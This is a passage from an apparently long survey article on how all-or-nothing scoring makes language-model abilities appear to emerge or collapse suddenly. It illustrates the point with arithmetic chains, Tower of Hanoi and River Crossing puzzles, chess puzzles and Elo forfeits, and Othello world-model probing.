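The most direct test would give a model the first steps of a correct solution and record how often it gets the next step right. If that rate rises gradually across the model sizes where final accuracy is flat, the jump is an artifact of scoring only the final answer.

Testers can also measure the probability that a model gives to a complete reference solution. This yields a number even for a model that would never solve the problem. But a solution can be worded in many ways, and a larger model may give the reference wording a higher probability without being any better at the maths. To control for this, testers can change one number in the solution to a wrong one and measure the probability again. The difference between the two log-probabilities then reflects the correctness of that step rather than the wording. Neither the loss curves in the 2022 survey nor Du and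 colleagues' graded scores covered chains of thought.

A cheaper option is to sort results by the number of steps, because compounding predicts how fast accuracy should fall. The chain-of-thought paper has one suitable task, in which the model joins up the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The solved examples all had two words. Here are PaLM's scores with a chain of thought, beside what compounding would predict from the two-word score if every word were equally hard:

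| Words in the name | PaLM 62B | Predicted | PaLM 540B | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 85% | | 99% | |
| 3 | 60% | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 13% | 72% | 63% | 98% |

Accuracy falls much faster than predicted as the names get longer, probably because three- and four-word names also require the model to handle names longer than those in its examples, which is a separate skill. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM got just under a fifth of the two-word names right and almost none of the longer ones. A researcher who tested only four-word names would therefore conclude that the ability appears somewhere between 62 and 540 billion parameters, even though testing two-word names would show clear progress by 8 billion.

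Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) came closest to the first test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that pairs common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total, which requires no planning. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn.

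The researchers then edited the transcripts so that every earlier total was correct, and measured accuracy on turn 100. This accuracy on a single step, given correct earlier steps, improved consistently with model size, with no flat stretch at zero, and was close to perfect for models with over 200 billion parameters. Still, no model family had more than four sizes, and adding a number to a total is far simpler than interpreting a word problem.

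### Training smaller models to reason

The figure of 10²³ FLOPs applied to models that had never been trained to write out their working and did so after seeing a few examples. Training can lower it greatly. In one case from the 2022 survey, researchers trained LaMDA models to write intermediate results for eight-digit addition, and this helped models with 40 million parameters or more. The 40-million-parameter model had used about 1,500 times less compute than the 68-billion-parameter LaMDA.

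Developers have since made such training routine. They give a model problems with checkable answers and use reinforcement learning to reward the attempts that succeed, so the model learns to write long stretches of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained this way, and Sinha and colleagues compared the two on a variant of their task that asks for many additions in a single turn. R1 managed over 100 additions, while V3, without written steps, could not reliably manage four. No other model answering directly got beyond six, from Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters to Kimi K2 with about a trillion.

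On this task, training a model to reason achieved what a 38-fold increase in size did not. The survey of emergent abilities suggests that a calculation with many sequential steps may need a network with about as many layers, which is one possible explanation. A model that writes down each intermediate result can reuse the same layers for the next step.

Writing out steps now helps small models at sizes where it mostly did harm in 2022, but the threshold has moved less when measured in training compute. Training a model with 4 billion parameters on about 4 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount by 2025, takes about 10²³ FLOPs. Some of the apparent progress at small sizes therefore comes from training small models for much longer.

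### The opposite claim, a sudden collapse

In June 2025, researchers at Apple described a cliff in the other direction. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, kept the models fixed and made the problems larger. They used four puzzles:

- Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one.
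- Checker Jumping, where red and blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping.
- River Crossing, where actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too.
- Blocks World, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

Most of the experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3. Some used OpenAI's o3-mini and a 32-billion-parameter model derived from R1. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked the moves, and an attempt failed if it contained a single illegal move.

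On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better. On medium puzzles, thinking helped. Every model scored zero beyond some size, which depended on the model and the puzzle. Two other results made the paper famous. The thinking models began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, although they had most of their token allowance left. They also still failed at about the same size when the prompt contained the algorithm for solving Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models hit a fundamental limit in reasoning.

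The horizontal axis here is problem size, not model size, so this is not a claim about emergence. But the researchers reason the same way, inferring from a sudden drop in an all-or-nothing score that something in the model has failed.

### What Tower of Hanoi scores should look like

To move n discs, a solver moves the top n − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the n − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which comes to 2ⁿ − 1 in total. If a model gets each move right with a constant probability, its chances of a perfect solution are:

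| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time goes from near-perfect to near-zero success between 5 and 12 discs. The drop is especially steep because the axis counts discs rather than moves. Each added disc roughly squares the probability of success, so 60% becomes 36%, then 13%, then less than 2%.

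This fits one of the reported collapses fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of its attempts with eight discs and none with nine. Squaring 18.2% gives a success rate of about 3%, and at that rate there is a 43% chance that 25 attempts would all fail. The result at nine discs can therefore be explained without a new kind of failure.

In the revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues answer a related criticism, that the models failed because of random sampling. They set R1's temperature to zero, so that it always wrote its most probable token, and it still collapsed, now at eight discs. That rules out sampling but not compounding errors, since a model can make mistakes at a steady rate without picking tokens at random. The test also has very little resolution, because each number of discs has only one starting position, so at temperature zero a model gets essentially one attempt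 per size.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen wrote the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), largely with the model Claude Opus. It shows that the River Crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the original paper included such puzzles and counted every attempt as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them. They also dropped Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs because of Lawsen's other main point, that long solutions don't fit in the output.

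The second point doesn't explain why the models were already failing at eight or nine discs. At Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move, those solutions take only 3,000 to 5,000 tokens. The allowance of 64,000 is enough for 12 discs, which take about 41,000 tokens, but not for 13, which take 82,000. Lawsen acknowledges the earlier failures and suggests that models stop early by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long.

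Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 discs. They nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials to give a firm figure. The programs show that the models know the algorithm, which is in many textbooks, but not that they can carry it out for 32,767 moves. Like the Apple finding that supplying the algorithm makes no difference, this result suggests that the models fail at carrying out a plan they already have.

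Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explains the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, each time starting from where it had left off. It still began to fail at around eight discs. They concluded that output limits only partly explained the failures. That seems right, although splitting up the task doesn't stop errors from compounding, since all 255 moves for eight discs still have to be correct.

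Their River Crossing results are stronger evidence against a general collapse, because the number of crossings doesn't determine how hard this puzzle is. They used only solvable puzzles, with ten attempts at each, and Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That takes nearly 200 crossings, but it is easy once one sees the repeating routine of two pairs rowing over and one pair rowing back. The hard cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

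### Errors that are not independent

Some of the Apple results survive these replies and don't fit a constant error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which takes 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, its accuracy per move was about 99.8%. At that rate, its failed attempts should have gone wrong around move 120 on average with eight discs and around move 370 with ten. Shojaee and colleagues report first errors at about move 40 or 50 with eight discs and about move 100 with ten. With 12 discs, Claude sometimes went wrong before move 50. These figures are rough, but the model seems to make more mistakes per move in bigger puzzles, even in the early moves. In River Crossing with three pairs, its first error came as early as move 4 of 11, which an accumulation of rare errors can't explain.

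Stopping early accounts for some failures as well. In an example from *BeyondBench* (2025), Qwen3-4B, with thinking turned off, attempted the puzzle with seven discs, which takes 127 moves. It made 22 correct moves and then an illegal one, but continued to move 63, where its output stated that the puzzle was finished. A complete solution for six discs takes exactly 63 moves. All-or-nothing scoring gives this attempt the same zero as one that fails on the first move.

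Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a formula for errors that build up. They found that independent errors fitted their data poorly. In their account, small inaccuracies accumulate as a model attends to more and more similar tokens, and it writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task, c, through two fitted numbers:

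accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here r is a noise rate per token and q is the number of ways in which the model is likely to go wrong. Γ is the gamma function and γ its incomplete version. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). To see the difference from independent errors, take two models that both succeed half the time on tasks of length 100:

| Length of task | Independent errors | Accumulating errors, q = 2 |
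| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 400 | 6% | 4% |

The formula behind the right-hand column is smooth and uses the same two constants throughout, even though the results look like mastery followed by collapse. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, including arithmetic and reversing lists, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases, was systematically off in some and failed completely in one. They present it as an alternative to the claim that reasoning collapses.

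Sinha and colleagues found another reason why errors cluster. They edited the transcripts of their addition task again, this time putting mistakes into the model's earlier totals. The more mistakes a transcript contained, the more the model made on turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. Versions of Qwen3 with thinking enabled were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. That may be because of their reinforcement learning, or because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context and they worked out each turn afresh.

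*LEAD* (2026) describes a way to separate these causes in Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. The model gets the solution strategy and the current position, but none of its earlier moves, so past mistakes can't influence its answer. It then writes one move and the resulting position. Checking both shows whether the model chose a bad move or chose a good one but wrote down the wrong position.

### Small gains per step and longer tasks

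The arithmetic that makes long tasks fail also makes them improve quickly. If a model gets each step right with probability p and can't repair mistakes, the longest task it completes with probability s has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a success rate of one half, this gives about 7 steps at 90% accuracy, 69 at 99%, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. Sinha and colleagues draw the conclusion in their title: progress may seem to be levelling off on a test of single steps, where a model can only go from 99% to 99.9%, while the length of task it can finish grows tenfold.

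In a comparison of leading models from 2025, GPT-5 could do 2,176 additions in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the formula's assumptions, GPT-5's result corresponds to 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini's to 99.8%. On a test of 1,000 additions, the same formula gives GPT-5 a success rate of about 90%, Claude 60%, Grok 56% and Gemini 16%. The gap between GPT-5 and Gemini is therefore less than 0.2 percentage points per step but more than 70 points on the whole task.

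The formula is only a guide, because real models do worse than it predicts. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn of the original task but made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Adding up a list is also unusually forgiving, since a model can do the additions in any order.

The same collapse has appeared in tests of newer models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. As before, a solution counted only if it was entirely valid. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but fell rapidly, often by more than 50%, past a size that varied by puzzle.

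They argue that a model that really reasons should get worse gradually, and that an abrupt fall points to shallow pattern-matching. But in their section on Tower of Hanoi, they note that a constant accuracy per move already produces a sharp collapse, which undermines this argument. They also define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls fastest, and every falling curve has such a point. The results are good evidence that models in 2026 still fail on large puzzles. Only scores for individual moves could show whether the models fail for a new reason past the threshold.

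*ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on a more practical task, writing code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event sets off the next. Scores for both Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra fell as the number of stages grew. On one set of tasks, Fable 5.1's score dropped sharply at around five stages when it worked alone, but declined more gradually when it worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. GPT-6 Astra held up best inside Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. Whether the same model's performance drops suddenly or gradually can therefore depend on the software it works in.

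## Playing chess and other board games

The simplest chess test, BIG-Bench's checkmate-in-one task, requires only one move, so errors can't compound over a series of moves. A model reads the moves of a game so far and has to write the move that ends it by attacking the opponent's king so that it can't escape. An answer is scored as correct only if it exactly matches the winning move. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed chess among the tasks on which no language model had yet beaten chance, which made it a candidate for a future jump.

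### Galactica and the choice of chance level

Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022), in *Galactica*, ran the puzzles on five sizes of Galactica, a family of models that Meta trained mainly on scientific text. As a side project they had added 19,426 chess games to the training data, with each position drawn as a grid of letters, and they drew the puzzles the same way. BIG-Bench has 3,498 of these puzzles, so the percentages convert into whole numbers of right answers:

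| Galactica model | Accuracy | Right answers | Share of legal moves needed if it chose among them at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 125 million | 0.54% | 19 | 19% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.43% | 15 | 15% |
| 6.7 billion | 1.77% | 62 | 62% |
| 30 billion | 1.29% | 45 | 45% |
| 120 billion | 3.03% | 106 | 106% |

Whether the largest model beat chance depends on how the guesses are made. Random text would almost never match the winning move, so by that standard even 19 right answers are impressive. Picking a legal move at random works much better. Chess positions have about 35 legal moves on average, and if one of them is mate, a random pick is right 2.9% of the time, or on about 100 of the puzzles. The largest model's 106 is well within the range of luck for that kind of guessing. A guesser who also knew that checkmate has to attack the king would choose only among moves that give check, and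 if there were three of those, would be right a third of the time.

The figure of 35 is an average for chess in general and may be wrong for these puzzles. A player about to give mate often has a queen or rooks on open lines, and so has more legal moves than usual. With 45 legal moves per position, the guesser would get only 78 puzzles right, and a score of 106 would be clearly above chance. The chance level also depends on how much the number of legal moves varies, because it is the average of 1/n over positions with n legal moves. If half the positions had 20 moves and half had 50, the average would still be 35, but the guesser would score 3.5%. Taylor and colleagues don't report the number of legal moves, though a chess program could count them in minutes.

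The last column of the table applies the method used earlier for colour names, assuming 35 legal moves. Its figures match the numbers of right answers only because 3,498 is almost exactly 100 times 35. If the smallest model wrote a legal move 19% of the time and the largest nearly always did, the whole rise could come from learning how the pieces move, with no progress at finding mates. The fall from 62 to 45 between the third and fourth models could easily be luck. So these results show no emergent ability by the usual definition, and we can't tell from them whether one was developing.

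### Chess training and a one-line hint

A much smaller model did far better a year later. In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) further trained RedPajama, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 17.5 million online games, 3.2 million puzzles, and chess books, blogs and forums. They called the result ChessGPT-Base, then trained it on conversations to make a chat version. They tested all three models on the BIG-Bench puzzles, with and without an added line saying that White or Black can checkmate in one move.

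| Model | Exact match | Exact match with hint | Multiple choice | Multiple choice with hint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedPajama | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 26.5% | 71.4% | 13.6% | 66.1% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 59.4% | 56.8% | 15.4% | 11.3% |

The hint added 45 points to the base model's exact-match score, probably because the model had learned to continue game records, mostly from amateurs, who sometimes miss a mate. A model that imitated those players perfectly would give the mating move a probability equal to the share of them who would find it. The hint changes the task from predicting a typical move to finding the winning one. Without it, a model family could get better at predicting human games while its scores on this test stayed flat.

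The multiple-choice scores look odd, since choosing from a list should be easier than writing a move unaided. If the options were the legal moves, random choice would score about 3%, yet RedPajama scored zero. The scoring method may put the right answer at a disadvantage because of its length. Chess notation adds symbols for captures and checkmate, so a winning move such as Qxf7# is longer than a quiet one such as e4, and each extra token lowers the string's total probability.

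Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, tried the hint on a new set of 300 puzzles with mate in one, two or three moves, and it barely helped. Over the 600 positions in those puzzles, ChessGPT-Base went from 27.9% to 30.5% and the chat version from 21.3% to 25.8%. The gains can't be small only because the puzzles are harder than BIG-Bench's. Every puzzle ends with a position one move from mate, so these make up half of the 600, and a gain of 45 points on them alone would have raised the total by more than 20. Tang put the hint before the rest of the prompt, while Feng and colleagues put it after, and that may have affected the results more than it should.

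### A 25-million-parameter model that finds mates

Tang also trained KinGPT, a model with a fifth of the parameters of the smallest Galactica, on nothing but chess positions paired with the best move. One version learned from about 55,000 positions in games between chess engines (programs that play far better than any person). Another had those and 13.3 million puzzle positions. Dividing each model's right moves by its legal moves separates knowledge of the rules from skill at choosing:

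| Model | Legal moves | Right moves | Right moves as a share of legal ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RedPajama | 19.3% | 1.2% | 6% |
| ChessGPT-Chat | 76.3% | 21.3% | 28% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 83.7% | 27.9% | 33% |
| KinGPT, engine games only | 28.3% | 2.2% | 8% |
| KinGPT, puzzles and engine games | 99.5% | 84.6% | 85% |

The bottom row makes it hard to attribute Galactica's failure to its size. Tang concludes that high scores on chess puzzles come largely from pattern-matching and don't show that a model understands the game. KinGPT shows that the puzzles require no general ability. But Tang kept the test positions out of the puzzle data, so KinGPT can't simply have memorised the answers, and it is unclear what else "understanding" a mate in two would involve. The difference between the two versions of KinGPT is also less informative than it looks, because the weaker one was trained on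 about 250 times fewer positions as well as a different kind.

In another of Tang's experiments, models had up to ten attempts at each position, and a program rejected illegal or bad moves and explained why. RedPajama's accuracy rose from 1.2% to 21.2%, which Tang compares to the gain from training on chess. The right comparison is with a guesser who also gets ten attempts, and who would find a single winning move among 35 legal moves 29% of the time by trying ten different ones. RedPajama still did no better than guessing.

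### Graded scores for a single move

For checkmate-in-one, a model's probabilities divide in the same way as for compass directions:

p(mating move) = q × r

Here q is the total probability on legal moves and r is the mating move's share of that total. A model that picks legal moves at random can have a q of 1, so r measures the skill, as it does with directions. But r will stay low in a model that imitates players who miss mates. Testers also have to add up the probabilities of the different ways of writing a move, since Qxf7#, Qxf7 and f3f7 can all mean the same thing.

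None of these gives any credit for a good move that isn't mate. A chess engine can supply it. Engines rate a position in centipawns, hundredths of the value of a pawn, and Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, convert the rating into a chance of winning with a formula from the chess site Lichess:

chance of winning = 100% / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

The loss from a move is the player's winning chance before it minus the chance after it. That chance is 50% in a level position and 96.5% when the player is a queen ahead, which is worth about 900 centipawns. Giving away a queen loses 46 points in a level position but only 3 when the player is two queens ahead. Missing a checkmate when far ahead loses almost no points, although it counts as complete failure in checkmate-in-one. Engine scoring is therefore a poor substitute for r on these puzzles, and a better measure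 of play in balanced positions. Illegal moves have no engine rating, so testers have to report them separately.

To get a score that changes smoothly with the model's probabilities, testers can average the loss over all legal moves:

expected loss = Σ r(m) × loss(m)

where r(m) is each legal move's share of the probability. Kolasani and colleagues measured the loss only for moves that the models played, then sorted the losses into inaccuracies (10 points or more), mistakes (20) and blunders (30), which brings back the cut-offs that a graded score is meant to avoid. By this count, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, blundered on 11.2% at low effort and 4.2% at medium effort. GPT-4.1-mini found the engine's best move 4.1% of the time, hardly more often than random legal play would. The comparison is rough, because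 each model faced the positions from its own games.

The chance level also has to be calculated separately for different types of position. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models to play tic-tac-toe. Their best model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, chose a best move in 83.1% of positions with one or two legal moves and 63.6% of those with five or more. Random legal moves would score 76.0% and 39.2%, so relative to chance the model did better in the second group, where it closed 40% of the gap between chance and a perfect score, compared with 30% in the first.

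### How forfeits create a threshold

Most reports of chess-playing language models concern whole games, and the usual measure is the Elo rating. It predicts a player's average score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, from the difference in ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating)/400))

In the Elo system, a player's expected score is 0.5 points per game against an equal opponent, 0.76 against one rated 200 points lower, and 0.91 against one rated 400 points lower. To rate a model, testers play it against engines of known strength and find the rating at which its expected total equals its actual total. This method gives no finite rating to a model that loses every game.

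The formula is smooth, but an illegal move often loses the game outright. If a model makes legal moves with a constant probability, its chances of getting through 40 moves are:

| Legal moves | 40-move games completed | Rating compared with the opponent's, if it won every completed game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 13% | 333 lower |
| 99% | 67% | 122 higher |
| 99.9% | 96% | 556 higher |

The hypothetical player in this table wins every game it doesn't forfeit, yet its rating varies by almost 900 points depending on how often its moves are legal. Going from 99% to 99.9% legal moves adds more than 400 points. A plot of rating against model size could therefore show a jump in playing strength when the only change was a drop in an already small rate of illegal moves. The size of the apparent jump also depends on how the tester handles illegal moves. If a model gets three independent attempts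 at each move, and 95% of its attempts are legal, it will complete 99.5% of 40-move games without forfeiting.

Nagar and Tan provide a real case, though in tic-tac-toe. They entered their trained 1.5-billion-parameter model and the untrained original in an arena with leading commercial models, where an illegal or unreadable move lost the game. The untrained model forfeited 121 of its 160 games, while the trained model forfeited none of its 154. The trained model was rated 1525, compared with 1287 for the untrained one. In completed games, the trained model chose a best move 77% of the time, but Nagar and Tan could not calculate this figure for the untrained model because it finished so few games. The trained model also drew all 16 games against one of the faster commercial models.

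Forfeits can thus hide a model's skill. They don't explain the whole rating gap here, because training also raised the model's share of best moves in tests on single positions from 8% to about 76%. That share rose gradually during training. Entering the intermediate versions in the arena would have shown whether the rating also rose gradually or jumped when the forfeits stopped. Neither comparison involves a change in model size.

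### The odd case of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct

In September 2023, OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text instead of holding a conversation. It played chess surprisingly well when given the record of a game to continue. *Debunking the Chessboard* (Acher, 2023) tested it against chess engines and estimated its rating at about 1750 Elo, the level of a good club player. It made an illegal move in 16% of games, so about 99.6% of its moves were legal if games lasted 40 moves. The chat models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were much less reliable at chess, although GPT-4 was better at almost everything else.

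A year later the blogger Dynomight, in *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess* (2024), tested about a dozen models against the chess engine Stockfish on a weak setting. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct won regularly. The others lost through bad moves rather than forfeits, since Dynomight restricted the open models to legal moves and replaced the OpenAI models' repeated illegal attempts with random legal moves.

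One explanation is training data. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) mentions that GPT-4's training text included chess games, but only by players rated 1800 or higher. If the same was true of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, it learned from better games than a typical model trained on web pages. ChessGPT and KinGPT show how much chess data can improve play when a model's size is fixed or very small. But data alone doesn't explain why GPT-4 played worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

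Chat training might have damaged the chat models' skill at chess. ChessGPT allows a cleaner comparison than OpenAI's models, because its chat version is the base version with further training on conversations. On Tang's puzzles, the chat version made fewer legal moves (76% against 84%) and fewer correct ones (21% against 28%). It was also worse at keeping track of pieces in long games. But on BIG-Bench's puzzles without the hint, it did more than twice as well as the base version. Chat training seems to weaken play somewhat, but by less than the gap between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the chat models. Dynomight also found that open models without chat training lost, so avoiding chat training isn't enough to make a model play well.

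The third possible explanation is the prompt. A bare game record, unlike a conversation about a game, resembles the chess in a model's training text. In a follow-up post, Dynomight had GPT-4o copy out the whole game before each move, and the model played much better. This suggests that the chat model still had much of the skill but that an ordinary request didn't bring it out. The best explanation probably combines all three, with good chess data giving the model the skill and chat training making that skill depend more on the form of the request.

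None of these explanations involves a size threshold, and OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. A plot of the chess ratings of OpenAI's models in order of release would show a sudden rise and then a fall, caused by changes in data, training and prompts.

### LLM CHESS, ChessArena and Chess Puzzles

Kolasani and colleagues tested more than 50 models in LLM CHESS. At each turn, the model can request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. It forfeits after three invalid attempts in a row or ten exchanges without a move. Each model first plays 30 games against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. A score of 50% means as many wins as losses, and only models trained to reason scored higher.

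The models without reasoning training lost to a random player mainly by breaking the rules of the exchange, so their losses don't necessarily show total ignorance of chess. They lost 71.9% of their games this way and only 2.8% by checkmate, drew 24.6% and won 0.7%. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games, which usually ran close to the limit of 100 moves a side. It could follow the instructions and avoid losing, but it hardly ever beat an opponent that was moving at random. OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at medium effort.

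The strongest models then played an engine. The highest rating was 758, for o3 at low reasoning effort, slightly above that of the average player on Chess.com. A model also lost if it took too long to answer, and OpenAI's models timed out more often at higher reasoning effort, so the ratings partly reflect the speed of the service. These results date from 2025, before the current generation of models.

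Scores also changed a lot when Kolasani and colleagues altered the set-up. At low effort, o4-mini scored 73.3% against the random player in the standard version. It scored 96.7% when the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves and left playing as the only action, and 95% when the board was written in FEN, a compact standard notation. Without access to the list of legal moves, o4-mini improved to 86.7% while xAI's Grok 3 Mini fell from 61.7% to 36.7%, so a change in set-up can look like a gain or loss of ability, depending on the model.

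LLM CHESS could not detect a real discontinuity in its current form, because it mixes models from many developers, often of unknown size, and 30 games against an equal opponent leave a margin of error of about 124 rating points either way. Its most useful measure for this purpose is the loss per move, as judged by a chess engine. Measuring this loss across a family such as Qwen or Gemma, using the same positions for every model size, could show whether the choice of moves improves smoothly while forfeits keep the ratings low.

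*ChessArena* (2025) has models play one another in four modes, which differ, for example, in whether the model may reason before it moves. It ran more than 800 games with 13 models. None beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates human amateurs, and some failed to beat a player that moved at random. Ratings from such a league are relative. If every model improved by the same amount, their ratings against one another would not change, and a jump would show only in games against fixed opponents such as Maia. The paper's separate tests of rules, move choice and puzzles are more promising, because one illegal move doesn't decide the whole result.

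Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) tests models on 100 single positions rather than whole games. Each position has one best move according to Stockfish, and a model scores only if it submits that move. To make the positions new, Epoch AI started each game with six random moves by each side and let Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It then kept positions where the player had missed the best move, and dropped those where the answer was an obvious capture. This procedure is a good control for memorization. When the test came out in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%, but that figure is now a year old. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, got 75%, and one rated 1700 got 47%.

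An audit in October 2026 found that several versions of Claude often ran out of tokens before submitting a move, which scored zero, much as a forfeit does in a whole game. That month Epoch AI released a second version of the test, which asks a model for an immediate answer when it runs out of tokens. On the first version, a sudden rise in score between two models could have happened just because one of them finished its answers.

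With 100 puzzles, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 5 points, and random legal play would get about three right. Exact-match scoring can't detect a small model's improvement from terrible moves to reasonable ones. Researchers could build a better test from the same kind of positions, since Epoch AI has published the program that generates them. They could make thousands more, give them to one model family, and have Stockfish rate every legal move to get the expected loss at each model size.

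## How game skills develop during training

The chess ratings of commercial models reflect their data, chat training and prompts as well as their size. Small models trained from scratch only on game records allow a cleaner test. The rules of a board game are exact, so a program can check each move a model outputs and add up the probability assigned to all legal moves. Small models also take little enough compute that researchers can train them several times and save dozens of checkpoints during training. Researchers can then track how a skill develops instead of comparing finished models of three or four sizes.

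### Testing whether a model tracks the board

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer the size of a small GPT-2 on 15,000, 50,000 or 200,000 chess games. They wrote each move as two squares, so a bishop going from f1 to b5 is f1b5. This let them stop a game record halfway through a move, after "f1", and have the model predict where the bishop will land. Bishops can't move sideways, so an answer of g1 suggests that the model has failed to track which piece is on f1. If there is a pawn on g2, an answer of g2 suggests that it has failed to track that pawn.

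One study tested whether language models trained on chess games track where the pieces are. It added piece letters to a random share of the moves in the training data. At test time, each model received the moves of a game followed by "N", for knight, and had to name the square of a knight that could move. After 51 to 100 moves of play, the model trained on 200,000 games named a legal starting square every time, while the model trained on 15,000 games did so 91.3% of the time. Both models have the same number of parameters, so the improvement came from data alone.

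Toshniwal and colleagues counted legal answers separately from answers that matched the move actually played, because a match also depends on the players' taste. They also used a score that gives partial credit. If a bishop has five legal destinations and four of the model's top five answers are among them, the model scores 0.8.

### Reading the board from inside the network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, each given only as a list of square names. The model's top choice was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. Memorising games can't explain this, because a model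 trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves did almost as well (0.02%).

They then trained probes, small classifiers that use the activity in one layer of the network to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only compute weighted sums, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer reduced the error to 1.7%.

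Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got linear probes to work by labelling each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that accuracy with these labels exceeds 99% from the end of the fourth layer. A disc's colour depends on both its owner and whose turn it is. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't combine the two, so earlier linear probes missed a board state that the model represented. A badly chosen label, like a harsh scoring rule, can make a model seem to lack knowledge it has.

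Probe accuracy can also overstate what a network has learned from training. Always guessing "empty" is wrong on 47% of squares, but a linear probe on a network with random weights was wrong on only about 27%, because the network's activity still carries some information about the moves. Probe results from a trained network therefore need to be compared with those from a random one. Even a much lower error rate shows only that the information is present, and the network might not use it to choose its moves.

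Li and colleagues tested this by altering the network's activity until the probe showed a change in a single square. If the model relied on its internal board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the altered board. On average, 0.12 moves per position were wrong, compared with 2.68 when they left the activity alone. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. These results are much better evidence that the model uses its internal board than the probe's accuracy is.

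Measurements of a model's internals can improve well before its play does. One reason is that a move's legality may depend on several squares at once, so errors in the model's internal representation of the board compound, as they do over the digits of a sum. Another reason is that two ways of solving a problem can compete. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes small networks that first memorise sums and do badly on new ones for a long time. Measurements of their internals show a general method forming gradually during this plateau, but accuracy on new sums rises sharply only when that method takes over from the memorised answers. This pattern is called grokking.

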